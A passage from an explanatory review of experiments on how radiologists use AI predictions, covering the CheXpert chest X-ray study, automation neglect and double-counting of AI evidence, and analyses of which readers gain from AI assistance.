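The junior is much more likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but still benefits as long as the AI is wrong on less than about 33% of cases. The senior benefits only below about 16%, because the senior makes fewer mistakes for the AI to correct. An AI with an error rate between about 16% and 33% would mislead the junior more often but harm only the senior overall. This could reconcile these experiments with the British breast-screening trial, where the best readers seemed to get worse and the weaker ones improved slightly.

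Readers who seldom see a mistake may stop checking, so switching rates might change as errors become rarer. This wouldn't matter much at a 2% error rate, where the junior reader would gain 22.1 points and the senior 3.1 even if both followed every wrong suggestion. At a 10% error rate, following every wrong suggestion would turn the senior's gain of 1.8 points into a loss of 4.5.

An AI with a low overall error rate can also have a high error rate on the cases that matter most. Cancer is rare in screening, so an AI could miss many cancers and still be right about nearly every woman. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI missed 35% of the cancers. A 32-point fall in readers' sensitivity on those would lower their sensitivity across all cancers by about 11 points, before counting any gains on the rest. If the AI missed 10% and readers reacted in the same way, the overall fall would be about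 3 points, and a gain of 3.6 points on the other cancers would offset it.

Because most people are healthy, false alarms can outnumber the extra aneurysms found with AI. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, so 1,000 ordinary scans would include about 20. If AI helped inexperienced readers as much as it did in Kim and colleagues' study, they would find about six more of these. If the AI also raised false alarms on 10% of the healthy scans, and readers reacted as they did in the study, they would report about 15 more aneurysms that weren't there. Many radiologists might accept that trade, and those in the study overwhelmingly agreed that missing an aneurysm was worse than a false alarm.

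High error rates also occur outside artificial tests. The AI in Rainey and colleagues' study had performed well in the laboratory, but it was right on only 12 of 21 X-rays from a hospital, and none of its errors had been planted. A department that adopts a tool because of its laboratory results could face an error rate closer to the rates in these experiments than it expects.

The best evidence of a net benefit in practice comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%, so the trial tested a new way of organising screening as well as the effect of showing radiologists an AI's output. The trial is good evidence that AI errors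 needn't outweigh the gains across a whole programme, but we can't tell from these averages whether some readers became less accurate.

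## Chest X-rays: how 227 radiologists combined AI predictions with their own judgment

Most of the experiments so far recorded a final decision, such as whether to recall a woman for more tests. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked radiologists for probabilities, and for some of them collected answers about the same patient with and without AI. They could therefore measure how much and in which direction radiologists changed their estimates after seeing the AI's prediction, and whether the evidence justified the change.

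### The experiment

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Agarwal and colleagues independently varied whether the radiologists also saw each of two other pieces of information, which gave four conditions.

| | Without AI prediction | With AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Without clinical history | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| With clinical history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

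The clinical history contained the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. It can help when the image is ambiguous. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung could be fluid, pus or blood, and if the patient has no persistent cough, pneumonia becomes less likely and cancer more likely. The AI, CheXpert, used only the image. It was a neural network published in 2019 and trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and it gave only a probability for each possible finding.

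Before they started, the radiologists read a summary of the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. They then used a slider to give the probability that each finding was present. If they hadn't ruled a finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something wrong with the heart or the middle of the chest).

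The radiologists took part in one of three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition |
| 2 | 33 | Read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient |
| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it |

No radiologist in design 1 saw the same patient twice, so memory can't affect the results, but the design can't show how a radiologist's view of a particular patient changed. Design 2 can show this if radiologists forget the AI's earlier predictions. They seem to have forgotten them, because predictions from the first session had no visible effect on answers in the second. In design 3 the unaided reading always came first, which avoids the memory problem but mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look.

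Most chest findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues graded the radiologists' answers against a panel of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience. The specialists read all 324 cases with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. On the two main findings, 14.7% of the judgments met that threshold. A radiologist's error is the distance between their probability and the panel's verdict, so someone who gives 30% to a finding that the panel ruled out has an error of 30 points.

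The radiologists seem to have taken the task seriously. They agreed with the panel about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays for patient care. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Closer to the AI, but no more accurate

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists using the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only ranking, so a radiologist whose probabilities are all much too high can still score well.

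The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided answers raised the AUC to 0.88. So most radiologists would have ranked the cases better by copying the AI, and better still by combining its predictions well with their own.

The radiologists paid attention to the AI. When they could see its prediction, the average gap between their probability and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. But their average error, which was 22.6 points without AI or clinical history, rose by only 0.3 points with the AI, with a standard error of 0.4. That is consistent with no effect, and it makes an average improvement of more than about half a point unlikely. Clinical history reduced the error by 4.0%, or 0.9 points. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

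Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used a different measure on the same data and found a small gain with AI. He converted each probability into a yes or no using a 50% cutoff. Across all 15 findings with AI predictions, accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. This measure is less sensitive to missed disease because most of the findings are rare. For 13 of the 15, always answering "no" would have matched the panel about 96% of the time.

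The average effect was close to zero because the AI's predictions helped in some cases and harmed in others. Seeing the prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a finding less than a 20% chance, and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. There were too few predictions above 80% to say much about them. Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the cases by the probability the radiologist gave without AI. Seeing the AI's prediction improved accuracy when radiologists had been unsure, and reduced it when they had been confident, usually correctly, that a finding was absent.

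The results sorted by the AI's prediction are more convincing than those sorted by the radiologist's own answer. Sorting by the radiologist's unaided answer, which is also the baseline, means that regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Even without AI, a very low answer will tend to rise on a second reading, and one near 50% will tend to move towards the right verdict. The AI's prediction for a given X-ray never changes, so sorting by it doesn't select readings that were unusually good or bad by chance.

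With AI, 48% of the radiologists improved on average. About half would improve by chance even if the AI had no effect, so this figure alone doesn't show much. Agarwal and colleagues cite a separate analysis of the same data, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which found that experience and unaided accuracy don't reliably predict which radiologists benefit from AI.

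### A formula for combining two opinions

Why would radiologists move towards a fairly accurate AI without becoming more accurate themselves? Agarwal and colleagues try to explain this with a formula that uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes about −2.2 and 90% becomes about +2.2. The advantage of this scale is that independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The formula is:

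log-odds with AI = b × the AI's evidence + d × the radiologist's own log-odds

The radiologist's own log-odds come from the unaided answer. They already reflect how common the finding is, what the radiologist saw on the X-ray and any clinical history.

The evidence from an AI prediction is the natural log of a ratio, which is how often the AI gives that prediction when the finding is present divided by how often it gives it when the finding is absent. The evidence is log 6, or about 1.8, if the prediction is six times as common when the finding is present, and zero if it is equally common either way.

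The weights b and d are how much the radiologist relies on the AI prediction and on their own judgment, respectively. An ideal reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1. A radiologist shows automation neglect if b is less than d, and automation bias if b is greater than d.

There are two ways to calculate the AI's evidence, and they can give very different answers. Its "stand-alone" evidence comes from comparing its predictions across all X-rays, ignoring the radiologist's judgment. Its "added" evidence comes from comparing them only across X-rays that the radiologist would judge the same way, so it measures what the AI contributes beyond what the radiologist already knows.

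The AI and the radiologist look at the same image, so the radiologist's own assessment may already account for much of what the AI has detected. An ideal reasoner uses only the evidence that the AI's prediction adds to that assessment. Signal dependence neglect, or double-counting, means treating the prediction as if it were independent of the assessment.

### Why underweighting is safe and double-counting isn't

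If d = 1 and a radiologist uses the added evidence, giving a good AI too little weight can't leave the radiologist worse off on average.

Suppose a radiologist's own log-odds are x, the AI's evidence adds e, and the radiologist recommends follow-up whenever the log-odds reach a cutoff. An ideal reasoner ends at x + e. A radiologist who underweights the AI ends at x + b × e, with b between 0 and 1, which is a shorter move in the same direction. If the shorter move crosses the cutoff, the longer one must too. So whenever the AI changes this radiologist's decision, the new decision is the one the ideal reasoner would make.

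Suppose a radiologist starts at 10% and the added evidence should raise this to 40%. With b = 0.26, the radiologist reaches only 15%. If the cutoff for follow-up is 12%, the radiologist changes to the right decision. If the cutoff is 30%, the radiologist doesn't recommend follow-up and wastes the AI's help, but is no worse off than without it. (The better decision can still turn out wrong for a particular patient, so the guarantee applies to the average over similar cases.)

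The condition that d = 1 matters because a radiologist with d = 0.88 becomes less sure of their own judgment whenever an AI prediction appears, even an uninformative one. Such a prediction would move an estimate of 10% to about 13%, which could change a close decision for the worse. A radiologist with d = 1 can also be harmed if b is above 1, because they may move past the ideal reasoner's answer and over the cutoff.

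Signal dependence neglect removes the guarantee. The radiologist's assessment now moves by b times the stand-alone evidence, and that amount needn't lie between zero and the added evidence. The move can be too large, or go in the wrong direction if the two kinds of evidence point opposite ways. A smaller b makes the mistake smaller, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any positive b, there are possible cases where seeing the AI's prediction leads to a worse decision.

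Kong and colleagues found that double-counting lowers the average accuracy of people who put little trust in an AI only when the overlap is very large. This proof is about particular cases, so it doesn't contradict that result.

### One case, worked through

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, except for the weights, which Agarwal and colleagues estimated. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and for one X-ray a radiologist puts its probability at 10% while the AI puts it at 40%. Assume the AI is well calibrated, so the finding is present in 40% of the X-rays to which it assigns a 40% probability.

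The stand-alone evidence is the difference between the log-odds of 40% and those of the 10% base rate, or −0.41 − (−2.20) = 1.79. With b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, the radiologist's new log-odds are:

0.26 × 1.79 + 0.88 × (−2.20) = −1.47

This corresponds to a probability of about 19%. Nearly three of the nine points come from the radiologist becoming less sure of their own judgment (d below 1), and the rest from the AI's prediction.

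Whether 19% is too high or too low depends on how the AI behaves on X-rays like this one. Imagine 1,000 X-rays that the radiologist would put at 10%, of which 100 really have the finding. Suppose the AI gives a prediction of 40% to 30 of those 100. The right answer then depends on how many of the other 900 also get 40%:

| X-rays at 40% with the finding | X-rays at 40% without it | Right answer | A radiologist who moves from 10% to 19% |
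|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 40% | Moves the right way, but not far enough |
| 30 | 170 | 15% | Moves the right way, but too far |
| 30 | 470 | 6% | Moves the wrong way |

The AI's stand-alone evidence is the right evidence to use only in the top row, where its prediction is independent of what the radiologist saw.

In the bottom row, a prediction of 40% should make the radiologist less worried, even though it is four times the base rate. Suppose the radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow that is probably just two ribs overlapping. For X-rays like this, the AI usually predicts about 40% when the shadow is harmless and about 70% when there is real disease, so a prediction of 40% is mildly reassuring. The AI can still be well calibrated overall, because its other predictions of 40% fall on X-rays where the radiologist has more reason to suspect disease.

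The radiologists in the experiment seem to have made mistakes like this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that an ideal reasoner with the same information would have lowered them.

### Testing the model

Nobody can observe the AI's added evidence directly, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated it. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unaided answers. The added evidence is the difference between the log-odds of this combined prediction and the log-odds of the radiologist's unaided answer. Because a single unaided answer is noisy, they used other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray to correct for this. Designs 2 and 3 supplied 11,420 pairs of answers, each with one answer given with AI and one without.

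They then compared three models of how radiologists use the AI. The J-statistic in the last column measures how strongly a model's remaining errors are related to information they should be unrelated to, so a lower number means a better fit.

| How the radiologist treats the AI's prediction | b | d | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own judgment | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allows for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
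| Allows for overlap and also uses the patient's other findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

Formal tests favour the independent account over each of the other two (p < 0.001). All three accounts imply automation neglect, because b is well below d in each. In the two that allow for overlap, d is almost exactly 1, so underweighting the AI can't by itself make it harmful. But the radiologists' answers did get worse when the AI was unsure, and only the independent account, which includes signal dependence neglect, reproduces that result.

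As a further check, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the unaided readings by how the stand-alone evidence compared with the added evidence. The "with neglect" column below gives the predictions of the best-fitting account, and the "without neglect" column gives those of an account with only automation neglect. Negative numbers mean smaller errors with AI.

| Stand-alone evidence compared with added evidence | Share of readings | Observed change in error (points) | Predicted with neglect | Predicted without neglect |
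|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no larger | 25.1% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −14.3 |
| Same direction, larger | 52.4% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −6.0 |

When each row is weighted by its share of readings, the gains in the top row reduce the average error by about 2.4 points and the losses in the other two rows raise it by about 2.6. The gains and losses are both substantial, but they almost exactly cancel out. In the British breast-screening trial, the average effect was tiny mainly because the gains were small.

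The best-fitting account correctly predicts the sign of all three effects, but the effects it predicts are much too small, especially in the top row. Regression to the mean may be part of the reason. Readings are sorted into rows partly by the radiologists' unaided answers, so the top row probably includes many readings where the radiologist was wrong by bad luck.

Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of being sued could explain the results. It can't fully explain them, although it may have played some role. A cautious radiologist might report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's, and so would never lower an estimate. But the radiologists in the experiment lowered theirs, on average, when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

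### How secure are the two errors?

The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. The low value of b depends on using the radiologists' unaided probabilities as reported. After Agarwal and colleagues adjusted these probabilities to match how often the panel had found disease, the best-fitting account had b = 0.60 and d = 0.64, so the automation neglect almost disappeared. The independent account still fitted much better than the other two.

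The comparison between accounts wasn't pre-registered, so the researchers had some freedom to choose a test that gave a clear answer. It is somewhat reassuring that the pre-registered plan did specify an analysis of all findings with AI predictions, and that pooling those findings favours the same account (b = 0.26, d = 1.07). In a November 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the added evidence with a different machine-learning method and got b = 0.26 and d = 0.87. But all these estimates come from the same 68 radiologists, so they aren't replications.

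The formula itself may also be wrong. With the estimated weights, the AI's prediction in the worked example would move a radiologist from 50% to 61%, but one who started at 2% only to about 5%. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found roughly the opposite in another task. They asked 377 participants to judge from photographs of faces whether each person was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's prediction of which was more likely. Participants moved furthest when the prediction contradicted a confident judgment, and barely moved when it confirmed one.

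A formula like Agarwal and colleagues' explained 42% of the predictable variation in these answers, while a much simpler rule explained 91%. Under that rule, people who already lean the same way as the AI keep their answer, and everyone else moves part of the way towards 50%.

These people weren't experts, and they got a verbal recommendation instead of a probability. But Kovach and colleagues re-analysed the radiologists' data and found suggestive evidence that radiologists also changed their assessments most when they were confident and a fairly certain AI disagreed. If so, the formula understates how much confident radiologists change their assessments when the AI disagrees, which could be another reason its predicted effects are too small.

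"Neglect" may also not be the right word. To combine the two sources correctly, a radiologist would need to know how often the AI gives 40% to X-rays that look like the one on the screen. The training covered the AI's overall accuracy and showed 50 examples, and it seems unlikely that anyone could learn this from so little information. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned correctly from mistaken beliefs about the AI.

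The difference matters because feedback on individual cases might correct a mistaken understanding. If the errors can't be corrected, Agarwal and colleagues would give most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since written an editorial with the physician Eric Topol calling for a clear separation of roles, according to an RSNA press release (2025).

### The panel, the AI and the bare numbers

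All these results measure agreement with five specialists, who could be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues argue that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses moved closer to the pooled opinion of several experienced experts, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often accepts similar standards when it evaluates medical AI. The main patterns held under several changes to the standard, but some of the key numbers changed a lot.

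The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. The AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, instead of 78%, when the standard was the average opinion of the other radiologists working without AI. It beat 61% on cases where the specialists' average was clearly above or below 50%. So it may not be true that most of these radiologists would have done better by copying the AI.

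The AI's average effect also depends on the standard. For radiologists without clinical history, it is a gain of 0.6 points if the standard is the panel's average probability rather than a yes or no based on it, and a loss of 1.9 points if the standard is the opinions of other radiologists who saw only the X-ray. The second standard is somewhat unfair to the AI, since it penalises anyone who moves away from unaided opinion, even when the AI is right. The finding that the AI brought no large average benefit looks solid, but the average effect could be slightly positive or slightly negative.

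The evidence that clinical history helped the radiologists is weaker than it looks. The specialists they were compared with had also seen the history, so it could bring the two groups' assessments closer together even where it misled both. The history brought no improvement when the comparison was with radiologists who had seen only the X-ray. But that comparison is biased against the history, because it leaves out anything the history correctly reveals.

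CheXpert is also an old system. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. A newer AI could give fewer of the mid-range predictions that did harm in this experiment. But its predictions would still be based on the same image the radiologist reads, so the risk of double-counting would remain.

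The way the AI presented its predictions may matter more than its age. A radiologist who sees only "40%" can't tell whether the prediction is based on the shadow they have already dismissed or on something they missed. If the AI marked the spot or explained its reasoning, the radiologist might recognise the overlap and give the prediction less weight. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning improved radiologists' accuracy, which gives some reason for optimism. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test explanations, and they say it is an open question whether their results apply to generative AI.

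## Which radiologists gain from AI: experience, skill and calibration

The average effect of AI in the chest X-ray experiment was close to zero, but some of the 227 radiologists may have gained while others lost. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the radiologists' answers public, so researchers can look for traits that predict who gains.

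Two analyses of these data differ on whether skill predicts who gains from AI, but their results are compatible, mainly because any relationship is weak and hard to detect with this many radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, by Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), found that neither experience nor unaided skill reliably predicted who gained. When he considered accuracy and calibration together, Martin found that less accurate radiologists gained more, as did those whose confidence matched their accuracy.

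### How much do radiologists differ?

Yu and colleagues used 140 of the radiologists and all 15 findings that had AI predictions. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the expert panel's average probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI is the error without it minus the error with it, so a positive number means AI reduced error. The average effect was 0.053 points, with a 95% interval from −0.181 to 0.286.

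AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from −8.914 to 5.563 points. For comparison, the radiologists' unaided errors across all findings ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

These ranges already include a correction for luck. Most of the radiologists read different patients with and without AI, so someone who happened to get easier patients with AI would seem to benefit. The correction, called shrinkage, pulls each radiologist's estimate towards the group average, and pulls noisier estimates harder:

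shrunk effect = average + w × (radiologist's raw effect − average)

w = V / (V + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the radiologist's raw effect, and V is the variance of true effects between radiologists. To estimate V, Yu and colleagues took the variance of the raw effects and subtracted the part that sampling error would produce. Suppose the average effect is zero, V is 0.36 (a standard deviation of 0.6), and one radiologist shows a raw gain of 2 points with a standard error of 0.9. Then w is 0.31, so the shrunk gain is about 0.6 points.

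Yu and colleagues also split 136 of the radiologists at the median shrunk effect. The lower half lost 0.357 points on average and the upper half gained 0.472, with a p-value of 3.5 × 10⁻³⁴. The p-value is not evidence of significant differences between radiologists, as they took it to be, because the two halves of any sorted list of numbers will differ. Splitting 136 random draws from a bell curve the same way would typically give a p-value of around 10⁻³¹. The split is still useful as a benchmark because it shows how far apart a perfect predictor could put the two groups.

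The evidence for real differences between radiologists is that the raw effects varied more than sampling error would predict. If every radiologist had the same true effect, V would be close to zero and shrinkage would pull all the estimates to nearly the same number, but the middle half of the shrunk estimates still spans 0.8 points. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on the standard errors, since any noise they leave out counts as a real difference. A more convincing test would check whether a radiologist's gain on half the patients predicts their gain on the other half.

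### Experience and unaided skill

None of the three kinds of experience that Yu and colleagues examined predicted the effect of AI.

| Comparison | Effect in first group (points) | Effect in second group (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 years of experience vs more | 0.204 | −0.002 | 0.38 |
| Chest specialists vs others | 0.121 | 0.066 | 0.81 |
| Has used AI tools vs hasn't | 0.138 | −0.057 | 0.47 |

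Combining the three traits didn't help predict which radiologists would gain more from AI. Those with higher predicted gains improved slightly less than the others (0.070 points against 0.091).

Experience could still matter despite these results. The less experienced group gained 0.2 points more, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.7. The top of that interval is most of the 0.83-point gap that a perfect predictor could find. The sample also included only professional radiologists, whereas several earlier experiments compared trainees with specialists. The first few years of experience could matter a lot even if the difference between five and fifteen years matters little.

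Unaided skill is harder to study because of regression to the mean. Each radiologist's gain from AI is calculated from their unaided error, so comparing the two is misleading. Radiologists who happened to do worse than usual without AI will seem to gain from it, which creates a false link between low skill and gain.

If the AI has no effect, the slope of the false link between unaided error and gain equals the share of variation in measured skill that comes from luck. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variation, each extra point of unaided error will appear to add 0.2 points of gain.

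Yu and colleagues ran this naive analysis to show how misleading it is. Each extra point of unaided error was associated with 0.357 points of extra gain (p < 0.001). They then used split sampling, which measures skill and gain on different patients. For each patient, they calculated the radiologist's gain using the unaided error on that patient, and measured skill as the average unaided error on all the other patients, so a lucky answer on one patient could no longer affect both numbers. The association fell to 0.077 points, with a 95% interval from −0.097 to 0.251.

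Both figures include a second correction for noise in the measure of skill, which makes any real link look flatter than it is. Yu and colleagues divided each estimate by the share of the variation in measured skill that wasn't noise, which raised the split-sample estimate from 0.066 to 0.077.

Most of the apparent link between lower skill and larger gains from AI was an artefact, but a small real link may remain, so it is a little too strong to say that skill doesn't predict gain. In the split-sample estimates, weaker radiologists gained more on 13 of the 15 findings. The findings overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, the link remained statistically significant after correction for testing 15 findings (adjusted p = 0.038).

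AI assistance didn't do much to change who was best. A radiologist whose unaided error was one point larger than a colleague's still had an error about 0.75 points larger with AI. (This figure and the 0.077 should add up to 1, because gain is unaided error minus error with AI. They add up to 0.83, probably because the correction for noise is incomplete.)

### The size and direction of the AI's error

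The AI's error predicted the effect much better than any trait of the radiologist did. In this table, based on Yu and colleagues' results, "too low" means the AI gave a lower probability than the expert panel did.

| AI's error (points) | Share of readings | Effect overall | Effect when AI too low | Effect when AI too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 81.9% | +0.679 | +2.483 | +0.398 |
| 20–40 | 11.1% | −1.509 | +2.698 | −2.933 |
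| 40–60 | 5.0% | −3.556 | +2.089 | −5.018 |
| 60–80 | 1.9% | −6.569 | −3.560 (not significant) | −6.968 |
| 80–100 | 0.2% | −16.845 | No cases | −16.845 |

If we weight each row by its share of readings, the predictions that were off by less than 20 points added about 0.56 points to the average gain. The rest, fewer than one in five predictions, took away about 0.50.

The loss of 16.845 points is less certain than the 371 readings behind it suggest. In 316 of them, radiologists judged whether the X-ray was abnormal, and in the other 55 they assessed edema, or fluid in the lungs. Radiologists read each patient about 44 times on average, so the 371 readings probably involve only eight or so separate AI predictions.

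An AI prediction that is 40 points too low can still help. One likely reason is that the AI can be that far below the panel only when the panel thinks the finding is fairly likely. Some radiologists will have missed the finding, and even a low AI prediction can move them toward the panel's answer. The radiologist in the earlier worked example moves from 10% to 19% after seeing an AI prediction of 40%. If the panel's answer is 80%, the AI is 40 points too low, but the radiologist's error falls from 70 points to 61. If the panel's answer is 0%, the AI is 40 points too high, and the same move raises the error from 10 points to 19.

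The result isn't a reason to build an AI that deliberately gives low probabilities. The cases where the AI's probabilities were too low differed from those where they were too high, and Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from the pattern.

The direction of the AI's errors also helps to explain why AI assistance made nearly all the radiologists worse on some findings. For edema, the AI's probability was almost always too high. When Yu and colleagues split the radiologists by how AI affected their performance on edema, even the upper half did 1.6 points worse with AI, whereas for cardiomediastinal abnormality even the lower half gained 0.6 points. A department choosing where to use this AI might learn more by comparing its effects across findings than across radiologists.

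### Calibration and the age-guessing experiment

Martin's analysis follows an experiment reported in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026). In it, 732 online participants saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. Half the people in the photographs were over 21, and participants never learned whether they were right. The experiment randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's prediction for 80 of the photographs, while the other 239 saw no AI predictions.

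For everyone, Caplin and colleagues measured two traits on the 80 photographs that nobody saw with AI. Ability is accuracy, counting any probability above 50% as "over 21". Confidence is the probability a person gives to the answer they lean towards, so someone who says 20% is 80% confident that the person isn't over 21. The calibration score is:

calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

A perfect score is zero. A participant who is right 65% of the time scores −10 points whether their average confidence is 75% or 55%. Because the score compares averages, it doesn't show whether people know which of their answers are wrong. Someone who is 70% confident about every face and right about 70% of them gets a perfect score but can't tell when to listen to the AI.

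The researchers measured the effect of AI on the other 80 photographs, so luck on the first set couldn't create a false link between people's measured skills and their gain from AI. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. This gain was 2.16 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of ability and 1.35 points larger for each additional standard deviation of calibration. The estimated gain was nearly 10 points for people with low ability and good calibration.

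In the control group, which worked without AI, well-calibrated people did no better than others of similar measured ability. This suggests that the calibration score was not just measuring ability that the accuracy score didn't capture.

It is less clear whether calibration itself helped. About 80% of participants were overconfident, and for an overconfident person of a given ability, better calibration means less confidence. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of participants were when working alone, so nearly everyone would have done better by deferring to it more. The experiment had too few underconfident people to test whether underconfidence is just as harmful.

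Caplin and colleagues support this reading in their online appendix, where they repeated the analysis using how far confidence exceeded accuracy. Each standard deviation of extra confidence reduced the benefit by 2.52 points when the AI was right and reduced the harm by 1.93 points when it was wrong, although the second effect wasn't statistically significant. In the accounting of repairs and new mistakes, confident people seem to have a lower a and a lower h, since they switch less often whether or not the AI is right. The AI was right on 76% of the answers, so the net effect was a loss of about 1.5 points per standard deviation. With a less accurate AI, the same confidence could have been an advantage.

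### Accuracy and calibration among the radiologists

Martin applied these two measures to all 227 radiologists. He adapted split sampling from Yu and colleagues, so a radiologist's traits always came from different patients than the unaided answers used to calculate the gain. His model is:

gain = constant + βA × accuracy + βC × calibration + adjustment for the experiment's design

Gain is accuracy with AI minus accuracy without it, in percentage points. Both traits are measured in standard deviations, so βC is the difference in gain between two equally accurate radiologists whose calibration differs by one standard deviation.

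| Traits in the model | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.009 (p = 0.960) |
| Both | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |

Calibration alone does not predict how much a radiologist gains from AI, but it does once the model includes accuracy. This can happen because well-calibrated radiologists also tend to be accurate, with the coefficients implying a correlation of about 0.7. Better calibration goes with a larger gain and higher accuracy with a smaller one, so the two roughly cancel out unless the comparison is between radiologists of equal accuracy.

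These effects are small. A difference of 0.493 percentage points is about one extra correct answer in 200, or one for every 13 or 14 patients with 15 findings each. But it is nearly as large as the average gain, which was 0.52 points. For a radiologist of average accuracy, the model predicts a gain of about 1 point if calibration is one standard deviation above average, and almost no gain if it is one standard deviation below.

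Martin also gives predictions for radiologists who are high on one trait and low on the other. His coefficients imply that an accurate but badly calibrated radiologist would lose about 0.7 points. If both traits are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.7 between them, fewer than one radiologist in a thousand would be at least one standard deviation above average in accuracy and at least one below average in calibration. A sample of 227 probably contains nobody like that, so this prediction is an extrapolation.

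Accuracy is also an odd measure of skill here, because most findings are rare. By the frequencies in Yu and colleagues' tables, always answering "no" would be right about 94% of the time across the 15 findings, more often than the average radiologist. Some of the "less accurate" radiologists may report more findings than the panel does, and the AI may have helped them by making them report fewer. The age-guessing experiment didn't have this problem, because half the faces belonged to people over 21.

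### How robust is the calibration result?

Martin reports many alternative versions of the analysis. Better calibration was associated with a larger gain from AI in all of them, but in several the association was no longer statistically significant.

| Version | Radiologists | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 227 | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |
| Design 1 only | 159 | −0.748 (p = 0.061) | +0.481 (p = 0.174) |
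| Design 2 only | 33 | −0.412 (p = 0.004) | +0.153 (p = 0.302) |
| Design 3 only | 35 | −0.697 (p = 0.052) | +0.812 (p = 0.009) |
| Designs 1 and 2 | 192 | −0.654 (p = 0.026) | +0.393 (p = 0.132) |
| 140-person subsample | 140 | −0.431 (p = 0.195) | +0.337 (p = 0.246) |
| Equal weight for each radiologist | 227 | −0.704 (p = 0.015) | +0.501 (p = 0.054) |
| Calibration within ten probability ranges | 227 | −0.655 (p = 0.029) | +0.363 (p = 0.238) |

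Losing statistical significance in a smaller sample is unsurprising, and design 1 gives almost the same calibration estimate as the main analysis. But the statistical significance depends on the 35 radiologists in design 3, whose measured gain includes the benefit of a second look. Perhaps well-calibrated radiologists are better at finding their own mistakes the second time, which would have nothing to do with AI.

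Another concern is that the link is weaker when calibration is measured across ten probability ranges. This measure compares a radiologist's probabilities with how often the finding was present within each range, which is closer to what calibration usually means than a comparison of two averages.

Some changes to the analysis strengthened the result. When Martin measured accuracy against the opinions of other radiologists in the experiment instead of the panel's, the calibration estimate rose to 0.671 (p = 0.001). However, he didn't preregister the analysis, and he co-wrote the age-guessing paper whose finding he was testing.

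### Reconciling the two analyses

Yu and colleagues tested whether skill alone predicts who gains, whereas Martin tested whether it does so among radiologists with similar calibration. When Martin looked at accuracy alone, his result was in the same direction as theirs and also fell just short of significance.

Yu and colleagues also measured skill differently, using the size of the error in a radiologist's probabilities. This error can be large because the radiologist gets many answers wrong or because their confidence in those answers is too high or too low. If Martin is right, radiologists with the first problem gain more from AI and those with the second gain less, so a measure that combines the two could show almost no link between skill and the gain from AI.

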